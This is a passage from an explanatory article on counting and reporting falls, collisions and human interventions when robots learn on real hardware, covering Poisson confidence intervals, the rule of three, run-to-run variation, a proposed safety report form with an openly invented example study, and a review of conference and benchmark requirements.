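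A team can write down the acceptable reasons for excluding a run beforehand, so that it doesn't choose exclusions after seeing the results. A power cut in the building is a good reason, and a lost connection is acceptable unless a fall pulled the cable out. *SafeExplorer* states that it excluded no runs after the fact, and it prints the number of runs for each tuning condition. One Go1 condition has nine runs while the others have ten, which readers would not have noticed from the averages alone.

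## How much a small number of events can show

Even a complete count of safety events depends partly on luck. A robot that fell four times in one training run might fall twice or seven times in another run of the same method. The count is therefore only an estimate of an underlying rate, and because most hardware studies record few events, the true rate may be several times higher or lower than the estimate.

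### The Poisson model

Statisticians usually model counts of rare events with the Poisson distribution. If a robot falls λ times per hour on average, the probability of exactly r falls in T hours is

P(r) = e^(−λT) · (λT)^r / r!

The model assumes that the rate of falls stays constant, that one fall doesn't change the chance of another, and that the team doesn't use the count to decide when to stop, for example by ending a session after a long stretch without falls. Learning robots often violate the first two assumptions. The model is still a good starting point because real counts usually vary more than it predicts, so its intervals show roughly the least uncertainty a study can have.

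A 95% confidence interval is the range of rates that fit the count reasonably well. If the true rate were at the lower end, a count of r or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, a count of r or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (2021) gives the exact limits for the expected number of events:

lower limit = ½ · χ²(0.025; 2r)

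upper limit = ½ · χ²(0.975; 2r + 2)

Here χ²(p; n) is the value that a chi-square variable with n degrees of freedom falls below with probability p. Any statistics program can calculate it, and *Calculation of sample size guaranteeing the required width* (2018) includes a short function in the programming language R. Dividing both limits by the exposure gives the interval for the rate.

| Events counted | 95% interval for the expected number |
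|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 50 | 37 to 66 |

### Two published counts

Yang and colleagues report fewer than five falls in 115 minutes on their four-legged robot. Four falls would be about 2.1 per hour, with an interval of 0.6 to 5.3. But "fewer than five" could also mean one, which would be about 0.5 per hour, with an interval of 0.01 to 2.9. Yang and colleagues could easily have removed this second source of uncertainty by reporting the exact number.

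Ha and colleagues needed two manual resets in three flat-ground runs of an hour and a half each. That is 0.44 resets per hour of elapsed time, with an interval of 0.05 to 1.6, so the true rate could be anywhere from one reset in 20 hours to three in two hours. Robot time was only about two hours in total, so the rate per hour of robot time is 1.0, with an interval of 0.12 to 3.6.

### What zero events support

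If a robot's true rate is λ, the probability that it gets through T hours without a fall is e^(−λT). This probability drops to 5% when λT is about 3, so after T hours without a fall, the upper 95% limit for the rate is

λ ≤ 3 / T.

This is the rule of three. (The table gives 3.7 for zero events because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end.) The rule also works for separate attempts. If none of n attempts contained a collision, the upper limit for the probability of a collision is about 3/n, provided n is larger than about 30.

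One hour without violations therefore supports the claim that the robot averages fewer than about three per hour. That is not enough to call the robot safe, since a robot that falls once an hour on average has a 37% chance of completing any given hour without falling. A team would need 30 hours without a fall to show that a robot averages less than one fall in ten hours.

Yang and colleagues recorded no falls in two tasks, which lasted 45 and 29 minutes. The upper limits on the fall rate for these tasks are 4 and 6.2 falls per hour. Both results are encouraging, but neither rules out a rate that would be a nuisance in a laboratory.

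The rule of three comes from medicine, where small trials often find no side effects. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the seminal discussion. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. For a rate, the 3 becomes −ln(α), which is 4.6 for 99% confidence (α = 0.01).

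When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients and the length of study. If a robot's log shows no collisions but misses half of those that occur, the upper limit for the true collision rate doubles from 3/T to 6/T.

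### Comparing two rates

Suppose an unprotected robot falls ten times in eight minutes and a protected one falls twice in the same time. If both had the same underlying rate, each of the twelve falls would be equally likely to belong to either robot. The unprotected robot would then have ten or more of the falls only about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because the counts are compatible with the unprotected robot's true rate being anywhere from barely higher than the protected robot's to more than 40 times as high.

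If two conditions have equal event rates but different exposures, T₁ and T₂, each event belongs to the first condition with probability T₁/(T₁ + T₂). Ha and colleagues report 20 to 30 manual resets over ten hours on the mattress and the doormat. On the lowest reading, 20 resets for those two surfaces combined, flat ground had 2 of the 22 resets but 31% of the time. If the rates were equal, a share that small would have a probability below 2%. Even these small counts are evidence that the rates differed, though not that the surface caused the difference.

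Planning a comparison requires an estimate of the robot time. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance (the power) of finding one that does. The normal approximation to the Poisson distribution then gives the hours needed for each method:

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

To separate two falls per hour from one, this is 7.85 × 3 / 1, or roughly 24 hours per method.

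| Falls per hour, baseline | Falls per hour, new method | Hours per method | Expected falls, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2.4 | 71 |
| 2 | 1 | 24 | 71 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 235 | 71 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 9 | 22 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 110 | 385 |

Showing that a method halves the number of falls takes about 71 falls, regardless of the fall rate. A robot that falls often reaches that number in an afternoon, while one that rarely falls needs weeks. For an expensive humanoid, 71 falls may be too many. A study with fewer falls can still report its counts and intervals, but it can't be relied on to demonstrate a halving.

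These times are optimistic. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) points out that a waiting time calculated with the Poisson model is a lower bound on the time needed with real data.

### Rates that change during training

A learning robot usually falls more often at the beginning of training. The table shows an invented one-hour run with twelve falls.

| Part of the run | Falls | Falls per hour | 95% interval |
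|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 minutes | 9 | 27 | 12 to 51 |
| Second 20 minutes | 2 | 6 | 0.7 to 22 |
| Third 20 minutes | 1 | 3 | 0.1 to 17 |
| Whole hour | 12 | 12 | 6.2 to 21 |

None of the three rates lies within the interval for the whole hour. That interval still fairly describes the average over the first hour of training, but it is little help in predicting the rate in a second hour. A study should therefore report the rate by phase, and choose the phases before training so that nobody can draw the boundaries around a bad period. Reporting by phase widens the intervals. In this run, the rates for the second and third phases are too uncertain to show any improvement between them.

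Roltsch (2024), a reliability engineer, writes that testers of repairable systems "expediently assume" a constant failure rate. The National Academies say it is often more realistic to assume that replacing one part leaves the rest of a system about as worn as before, so the failure rate can change over time. For example, a robot may be more likely to fall again if an earlier fall loosened a screw.

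*Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, covers constant and changing event rates separately. One of its models for changing rates is the power law, in which the expected number of events up to time t is a · t^b. If b is 0.5, for example, a robot's expected total falls double when its practice time quadruples. This model suits steady improvement but not a policy that collapses late in training, as the Open Ant's sometimes did.

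Rates also differ between tasks. All the falls that Yang and colleagues report occurred during 28 minutes of two-leg balance, and none in the other 74 minutes. If there were four falls, the rate in that task was 8.6 per hour, with an interval of 2.3 to 22. If the rate were the same in all three tasks, all four falls would occur in those 28 minutes only about 0.6% of the time. The pooled rate of 2.1 per hour therefore describes none of the tasks well.

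### Why the run is the independent unit

Falls within a run are not independent, because they share a random starting policy and early experience. If a robot learns a clumsy gait in its first ten minutes, it may keep falling for the next hour. Both flat-ground resets in the study by Ha and colleagues occurred in the same run, but this could easily be chance, since two independent resets spread over three equal runs would land in the same run a third of the time.

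*SafeExplorer*'s simulated experiments, with ten seeds per method, give much stronger evidence. In a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. The table compares the square root of the mean number of falls per run with the actual standard deviation.

| Robot and method | Mean falls | Standard deviation | Poisson prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Recovery RL (adapted) | 1,298 | 2,492 | 36 |
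| HalfCheetah, CPO | 17 | 24 | 4 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 16 | 3 |
| HalfCheetah, SafeExplorer | 15.3 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| Ant, SafeExplorer | 866 | 718 | 29 |
| Go1, SafeExplorer | 830 | 216 | 29 |

In the first three rows, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. A fall count can't be negative, so most runs had few falls and one or two had a great many.

Treating every fall as independent can make results look far too precise. SafeExplorer's ten HalfCheetah runs had about 153 falls in total, which gives a Poisson interval of 13 to 18 for the mean number of falls per run. An ordinary interval based on the ten run totals is 5 to 26, more than four times as wide. The wider interval is the better one to report because repeating the experiment would produce new runs, and the number of falls varies from run to run by more than the Poisson interval allows for.

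The same principle applies to tests of final policies. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) tested five training seeds with 100 simulated attempts each and calculated the standard error from the five seed averages, not from the 500 attempts. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026), which evaluates robots on repeated factory jobs without resetting the scene, notes that one job's outcome can affect the next. A hundred jobs in one run can therefore be weaker evidence than one job in each of a hundred runs.

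The negative binomial distribution is a common way to model variation between runs. Its variance is μ + kμ², compared with μ for the Poisson model, where μ is the expected number of events per run and k measures how much the runs differ. Medical researchers use it to model how often people fall. *Development of a personalized fall rate prediction model in community-dwelling older adults* notes that most count data vary more than the Poisson model allows, and that the negative binomial was the best fit for fall counts from four groups of people.

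The number of runs needed per method then becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [μ₁ + μ₂ + k(μ₁² + μ₂²)] / (μ₁ − μ₂)².

With k = 0, distinguishing two falls per hour from one takes 16 runs of an hour and a half, the 24 hours calculated earlier. SafeExplorer's HalfCheetah results correspond to a k of about 0.86. If runs on a real robot varied that much, each method would need about 50 runs, or 75 hours. Doubling the length of each run would only reduce the number of runs to about 42, and would raise the total to 125 hours. When runs differ widely, adding a few short runs therefore helps more than adding many hours to existing runs.

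### Three runs or ten

The bootstrap calculates an interval without assuming a particular distribution. To apply it to falls, a program draws runs at random from the actual runs, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the study did. It then calculates the fall rate of this artificial study. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. The program must draw whole runs, since drawing individual episodes would treat episodes from the same run as independent.

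With only three runs, the bootstrap has very little data to resample. For the runs with 0, 0 and 2 manual resets, the interval is 0 to 2 resets per run, or 0 to 1.3 per hour. Its upper limit is lower than the Poisson limit of 1.6 because no artificial study can average more resets per run than the worst real run. If all three runs had needed no resets, the interval would have been 0 to 0, while the rule of three would still have given an upper limit of 0.67 per hour.

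*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) tested bootstrap intervals on 26 Atari games. The intervals were too narrow with three runs per game but reliable from about ten. However, ten runs of each game provide 260 results, compared with only ten from the same number of runs on one robot. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the method is less useful for a single task with few runs.

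In a simulated task from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), four types of interval computed from ten runs missed the true mean. On that task, accurate bootstrap intervals required about 20 runs, and a good estimate of the average required about 30. Average reward also varied between small batches in *SafeExplorer*, where one variant averaged 3,870 on HalfCheetah in a batch of five seeds and 2,608 in a batch of ten.

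Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarter of the results and averages the rest. This works well for scores across many games, where one very high result can dominate the mean. For safety, however, the runs with the most falls matter most, and the interquartile mean leaves them out. Suppose ten runs have 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 60 and 90 falls. The mean is 19.8, but the interquartile mean is 6.5 if the program drops two runs at each end. A reader who saw only the 6.5 would not know that two robots may have been wrecked. With three runs, a quarter is less than one run, so some programs drop nothing and return the mean.

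A study can use the interquartile mean to describe a typical run, but it should also report the mean and the worst run. Even ten runs may not include a rare, serious failure. If each run has a one in ten chance of going badly wrong, the chance that none does is 35% in a study of ten runs and 73% in a study of three.

Three runs per method are also too few for a comparison that treats runs as the unit. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so every run with the new method would have fewer falls than every baseline run one time in 20 by chance. Counting equally clear results in the opposite direction raises this to one time in ten, so three runs per method cannot meet the usual two-sided 5% standard. With four runs per method, the most extreme result meets it, at 2.9%.

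With three runs, the best option is to report each run's count and robot time, with the Poisson interval as a minimum for the uncertainty. Ten runs are enough to estimate roughly how much the runs vary and to add an interval that accounts for that variation.

### Statistical advice for robot experiments

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend that anyone testing learned policies on real robots print the number of attempts next to every percentage and analyse the uncertainty. In one of their examples, two robot arms had to flip and serve a pancake. Policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and policy B in 11 of 17 (65%). Assuming that every success rate was equally plausible before the tests, they calculated an 11% chance that B is the better policy. Ten times as many attempts with the same percentages would leave almost no doubt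 that A is better.

Their table also lists collisions, with none in 18 attempts for policy A and two in 17 for policy B. The same calculation gives about a 10% chance that A is more likely to collide than B. By the exact version of the rule of three, A's true collision probability could be as high as 15%, above the 12% observed for B.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also advise alternating between policies within a session, without telling the evaluator which one is running. One of their shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts before the laboratory was rearranged and in none of 8 afterwards, from the same starting positions. Changes like this can affect training runs just as much. If a team trains all its baseline robots in March and all the others in June, a worn joint or a new floor can look like an effect of the method, and confidence intervals don't account for this error. Randomizing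 the order of training runs across methods reduces the risk.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, calculates that estimating a single success rate with a margin of error of ten percentage points takes about 100 real attempts. It also cites a team at the Toyota Research Institute that uses 50 hardware attempts for each policy on each task and warns of robotics papers "measuring statistical noise".

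*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) calculates the smallest difference that a finished experiment could have reliably detected. Two robots differed by 24 percentage points at opening drawers, just above the detectable minimum of 23 points. With small subsets of the attempts, the apparent ranking could reverse. Researchers can do the same calculation for falls. With ten hours per method and a baseline of two falls per hour, a study could reliably detect only a drop to about 0.6 per hour. A paper that reports "no significant difference" after ten hours per method may therefore have missed a halving of the fall rate.

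Stopping a comparison early could reduce the damage it causes, but with ordinary tests, repeatedly checking the results makes a false alarm more likely. Checking five times at the 5% level raises the chance of one to about 14%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a test that remains valid however often a team checks, and it needed up to 70% fewer evaluations than standard methods. The test compares finished policies, whose behaviour stays the same from one attempt to the next. To use such a test for falls during training, a team would have to check after each complete run, because the fall rate changes within a run.

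## Filling in a safety report

A team that has defined its events, kept its log and counted its failures can fit the results on one page, using the ten-field form below. Any paper about training a robot on hardware should include the first seven fields, even if it makes no claim about safety, because other researchers may later want to use it as a baseline. A paper that claims one method is safer than another should include all ten, with counts for both methods.

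| Field | What to enter | Reason | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event definition | rule, threshold, sensor, closing window, date written | Readers cannot interpret a count without knowing what the team counted. | any hardware paper |
| Exposure | robot time and elapsed time | Robot time shows how often the policy failed while acting, and elapsed time shows how long the laboratory was busy. | any hardware paper |
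| Events | number in each severity class and each phase of training | Ten harmless falls matter less than ten repairs, and a total hides when they happened. | any hardware paper |
| Interventions | takeovers by people and by controllers, manual resets and emergency stops, all listed separately | An intervention can prevent an event that would otherwise be in the count. | any hardware paper |
| Performance | threshold, number of runs that reached it, falls before reaching it | A low count may come from a robot that hardly moved. | any hardware paper |
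| Runs | number started and finished, events in each | Leaving out broken runs can make a method look safer. | any hardware paper |
| Damage and repairs | broken parts, cost, repair time, injuries | These are the harms that the team wanted to avoid. | any hardware paper |
| Baseline | what differed between the methods, how much tuning each received | A reduction has no meaning without a comparison. | safety comparisons |
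| Failures outside the runs | events in pretraining, tuning and pilot runs, with simulation separate | A method may only move its falls to an earlier stage. | safety comparisons |
| Raw log | link to time-stamped sensor data and video | Readers can repeat the count with another definition. | safety comparisons |

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends reporting the rate of automatic takeovers with the specification of the detector that triggers them. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) recommends calling a person's intervention a rescue, so that the robot gets no credit for avoiding the harm. It also warns against treating a measured force as direct evidence about injury, so the form has separate fields for events and damage.

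One detailed log can provide the data for several fields in the report. Ai and colleagues calculated three measures of human takeovers from a single set of labels on their recordings. Anyone with such labels can also calculate a rate that their paper does not include.

### An invented study

The next table shows the form filled in for an invented study. A 12-kilogram four-legged robot learns to walk on a foam mat in five runs with a recovery policy and five without. The team plans an hour of robot time for each run. In both conditions, a built-in controller stands the robot up after most falls, and a supervisor holds a slack safety rope.

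| Field | With recovery policy | Without recovery policy |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | body below 12 cm, measured by depth camera 50 times a second; fall ends after 2 seconds above 12 cm; written before the first pilot run | same |
| Exposure | 5.0 hours of robot time, 8.5 hours elapsed | 4.5 hours of robot time, 11 hours elapsed |
| Falls in first, second and third 20 minutes | 45, 17, 8 (total 70) | 75, 43, 32 (total 150) |
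| Falls by severity | 61 continued unaided, 8 needed a person, 1 needed a repair | 131 continued unaided, 17 needed a person, 2 needed a repair |
| Near misses | not recorded | not recorded |
| Supervisor caught the robot before a fall | 6 | 2 |
| Recovery policy in control | 18% of steps | none |
| Manual resets | 8 after falls, 22 routine | 17 after falls, 19 routine |
| Emergency stops | 1 (tangled cable) | 3 (tangled cable) |
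| Performance: 0.5 metres per second for five minutes | 4 of 5 runs, after 8, 9, 10 and 13 falls | 3 of 5 runs, after 20, 22 and 26 falls |
| Runs | 5 started, 5 finished; 9, 11, 12, 14 and 24 falls | 5 started, 4 finished; 25, 28, 31 and 36 falls, and 30 in a run that ended after 30 minutes |
| Damage and repairs | cracked foot; $40, 25 minutes; no injuries | broken leg (ended the run) and stripped gear; $310, 2 hours; no injuries |
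| Baseline | not applicable | same learner, reward, mat, rope and starting policy; no tuning of the learner on hardware in either condition |
| Failures outside the runs | 50 hardware falls while tuning the recovery policy; 6,400 simulated falls while training it | none |
| Raw log | sensor data and video of all runs | same, with a 4-minute sensor gap filled from video |

A reviewer can check the form for consistency by adding up the falls by phase, by severity and by run. Each total is 70 with the recovery policy and 150 without it. A lower total would mean that some falls were missing from that breakdown.

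The entry "not recorded" is more useful than a blank, which readers might take for zero. The supervisor's catches matter little here, because even if every catch prevented one fall, the totals would rise only to about 76 and 152.

### Two sentences for the abstract

The team could honestly write: "We ran each method five times, for up to one hour per run. The quadruped fell 14 times per hour of robot time with our recovery policy and 33 times without it. Four runs with the policy and three without it reached the target speed. Tuning the policy caused 50 further falls."

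It could also include the sentence "With our recovery policy, a real quadruped learned to walk within an hour, and by the end of training it fell 80% less often than the baseline."

Both sentences come from the same data. The 80% reduction covers only the last 20 minutes of each run. In that period, the robot fell 8 times in 100 minutes with the recovery policy (4.8 falls per hour) and 32 times in 80 minutes without it (24 per hour). Over the whole of training, the fall rate was 58% lower with the policy. If the 50 tuning falls are spread over the five runs that used the policy, those runs average 24 falls each, compared with 30 without it, a reduction of 20%. The reduction would be larger if later runs reused the policy, because the tuning falls would be spread over more runs.

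The selective sentence also leaves out the run that never reached the target speed. A reader would probably expect a laboratory using the method to avoid four out of five falls, far more than this team avoided.

### Existing checklists

Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, propose a similar report card, with eleven items, to record the work of adapting a robot foundation model to a new robot. Robot foundation models are large models trained on data from many tasks and often many robots, and they can need a lot of adjustment to work on a new robot. One item covers stops, unsafe contact, interventions and recovery, and another covers robot time, resets and repeated trials.

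Domae and colleagues filled in a shorter version of the card for nine groups of methods from public papers. For seven of the groups, they could not find counts of safety events, interventions or recoveries. They also filled in part of the longer card for OpenVLA, a model that converts camera images and instructions into robot actions. There they noted examples of recovery but marked the number of stops and interventions as not reported.

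The card separates trials used to adjust a system from trials used to test it, much as the form separates tuning falls from falls in the main runs. But it puts stops, contact and interventions in one row and has no fields for severity classes or a written event definition. It would need these additions to support a comparison of training safety.

Domae and colleagues also suggest plotting performance against the amount of work done on the new robot, such as the number of demonstrations or human interventions. A reinforcement learning study could instead plot performance against training falls, which would give the same information as falls-to-success at several thresholds.

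Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask researchers to accompany a success rate with written success criteria, the number and timing of the attempts, the starting positions, and a description of the failures. They recommend that the designer of a behaviour write the criteria and that someone else judge the attempts, because this exposes gaps in the wording. In one case, three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two judged the attempt a failure and one a success. A team can test its definition of a fall in the same way.

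Their sample report also shows why safety events need their own field. The robot had to place an energy bar on a tray, and the criteria explicitly did not count collisions with other items as failures. This is a reasonable definition of task success, but a policy could knock over every other item on the table and still score 100%.

*ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed safety requirements. It describes a system in which a language model controls a robot through a set of software tools. For every group of real-robot trials, its checklist requires a test of the emergency stop beforehand and a record of who supervised, when each intervention happened, and why each trial ended. A takeover prompted by risk counts as a safety event even if the robot then completes the task. Trials excluded because of equipment problems must still appear in the published counts.

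Chen and colleagues had not yet completed a formal set of trials that met these requirements, so nobody has shown that their careful checklist is practical. During development, sideways grasping movements sometimes triggered protective stops, but they do not report how often.

### What conferences and shared benchmarks ask for

The instructions of two leading robotics conferences leave room for such a form but do not require one. The 2026 *Instruction for Authors* of the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) requires a section on limitations and failure modes. CoRL's *Instruction for Reviewers* describes tests on real hardware as the strongest evidence for methods meant for physical robots. CoRL does not ask authors in either document to report falls, stops or interventions during training. Because the main text is limited to eight pages, authors could put the form in the appendix, but the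 main counts belong in the main text because reviewers need not read the appendix.

The 2027 *Call for Papers* for Robotics: Science and Systems introduces two-stage review. Reviewers first judge the hypotheses and methods from a short paper, whose experiments may be missing or preliminary. They then assess the finished paper, which they cannot reject for negative results. The call does not mention safety during training, but the short paper would be a good place to commit to definitions of safety events before anyone knows which definition favours the new method.

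Recent shared benchmarks on hardware mostly test finished policies. *RoboDojo* (2026) gives each policy 180 attempts across 18 tasks and reports success rates and scores. *RoboArena* (2025) has evaluators in different places compare pairs of policies. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) runs many low-cost robot arms in parallel and releases every scored attempt as data. Researchers could search those recordings for collisions, but would not find the ones that happened during training. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares seven safe reinforcement learning methods, but only in simulation.

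ROBEL, an older benchmark by Ahn and colleagues, came closer. It counts how often joints approach their position limits or exceed limits on speed or electric current. Ahn and colleagues plotted these violations while two algorithms learned to keep an object turning with a robot hand. Both algorithms solved the task but often broke the limits. The researchers said in 2019 that existing benchmarks had largely ignored safety, and the conference instructions and hardware benchmarks above suggest that this has changed little for training on real robots.

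### Objections to a standard form

A common measure can allow for differences in robot size, which answers part of the objection that robots and tasks differ too much to share one. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) applies one rule to five simulated four-legged robots: a robot has fallen if its trunk drops below 60% of its standing height or tilts past a threshold. A robot that stands 30 centimetres tall has therefore fallen if its trunk drops below 18 centimetres, and one that stands 50 centimetres tall has fallen if its trunk drops below 30. The paper states an additional rule about joint limits for one of the five robots.

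Such a rule makes the counts more comparable, but one fall can still do more damage than another. The objection is therefore a good argument against a single safety score. A competition with real robot arms illustrates the problem.

*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety score for competing programs in simulation. In each episode, a program received 3 penalty points if the end of the arm left its permitted area, 2 if a joint exceeded its position limit, 1 if a joint moved too fast, and 0.5 to 2 if the program computed its actions too slowly. A program with at most 500 points over 1,000 episodes counted as "deployable".

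A program could thus leave the permitted area in 166 episodes, score 498, and still count as deployable if it broke no other rule. Another program could get the same score by moving a joint too fast in 498 episodes. The organisers needed a way to rank the teams, and the published weights at least make the ranking transparent. A research paper does not need a winner, so it can list the violations separately.

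Researchers may also object that the form takes too much work. Kress-Gazit and colleagues answer a similar complaint about their own questionnaire by noting that someone has to stand next to the robot during the tests anyway. The same is usually true during training, and software can fill in many of the fields. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system of 96 robots that collected data for a shared policy. The system logged a fault somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, and faults took up 1.3% of total robot time. These were system faults, not falls or collisions, but a program that can log them should also be able to log a robot's tilt.

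Other parts of the form require human work, such as sorting interventions by reason and checking unclear falls on video. Some evidence suggests that researchers would accept this work. In *Would human-robot interaction conferences benefit from more formal reporting?*, Holthaus, Rossi and colleagues (2025) asked nine researchers to review a reporting form for studies of people interacting with robots. The reviewers saw substantial value in it and suggested improvements. Their opinions do not show how long authors would take to complete such a form, or how accurately they would do it.

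The most serious objection is that researchers will try to improve any number they have to publish. The form makes several ways of doing so visible because they change another field:

- If the supervisor in the invented study had caught the robot 30 more times, the number of falls might have dropped from 70 to 40, but the number of catches would have risen from 6 to 36.
- Discarding the run with 24 falls would have lowered the rate from 14 to 11.5 per hour, but the form would show that one of the five runs was missing.
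- A slower robot might fall less often, but fewer runs would reach the target speed.

A lenient definition of a fall is harder to spot from the form alone, but anyone with the raw log can recount the falls using a stricter one. A pilot run that the team never recorded will not appear on any form. Leaving the counts out of papers would not remove the temptation to make training look safer, since authors could still choose which safety results to mention.

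### A common hardware test

The form makes studies easier to interpret, but differences between laboratories would still affect the counts. Comparing methods from different teams directly would require a common test, and its organisers would have to fix at least five things.

| What to fix | Why |
|---|---|
| Robot | Weight, motors and wear affect both how often a robot falls and what breaks. |
| Rig | Floor, padding, ropes and cables can prevent falls or cause them. |
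| Event definition | Different thresholds give different counts for the same movement. |
| Starting policy | A robot that can already stand will usually fall less than one that begins with random actions. |
| Supervision rule | A cautious supervisor prevents falls that a relaxed one would allow. |

The organisers would also have to set the training time and the performance threshold.

Ahn and colleagues reported in 2019 that D'Kitty, ROBEL's four-legged robot, cost $4,200 and took six hours to assemble. Two groups about 100 kilometres apart built copies of ROBEL's robot hand from the written instructions and obtained similar training results. Several laboratories could therefore build low-cost copies of the same robot, although the published results for D'Kitty came from simulation.

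Even within ROBEL, the definition of a fall depended on the task. In the walking task, an episode ended when D'Kitty tilted by more than 25 degrees. In the standing task, where larger tilts are normal, the limit was 90 degrees. A common test with several tasks would need a written definition of a fall for each one.

Suppose two laboratories each build two D'Kitty robots. At the 2019 price, the four robots would cost $16,800 and take 24 hours to assemble. Ten one-hour runs of a new method and ten of the baseline would take 20 hours of robot time. If resets and repairs double that time, as they roughly did in the invented study, one supervisor would need a full 40-hour working week.

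Replacement parts would probably cost much less than the supervisor's time. ROBEL's reported rate of about two broken motors per 1,000 hours implies an average of 0.04 broken motors over the 20 hours. But that rate covers the robot hand as well as D'Kitty, and a robot that falls hundreds of times may break motors faster.

Testing ten methods, each with its own baseline runs, would take 200 hours of robot time. Sharing one set of baseline runs would reduce this to 110 hours. But the robots would gradually wear out, so the organisers would have to repeat some baseline runs alongside each new method, which would add back some of the hours saved.

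The air hockey competition shows how much extra work a hardware test can involve. The three best teams played on the real table after the simulated tournament, but their programs first needed an extra safety layer, manual tuning and a lot of help from the organisers. Because of this help, Liu and colleagues based the final ranking on the simulated matches alone. All three teams performed much worse on the real table than in simulation. Training directly on the robot would avoid the move from simulation, but the organisers would still have to install and supervise every team's software. The rules would need to set how much help each team may receive, since an organiser who corrects a dangerous setting before the first run also prevents falls.

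The choice of robot would also limit what we can conclude from the results. D'Kitty is light and can walk upside down, so a test on it could show which methods lead to fewer falls, but not how much damage those falls would do to a full-size humanoid.
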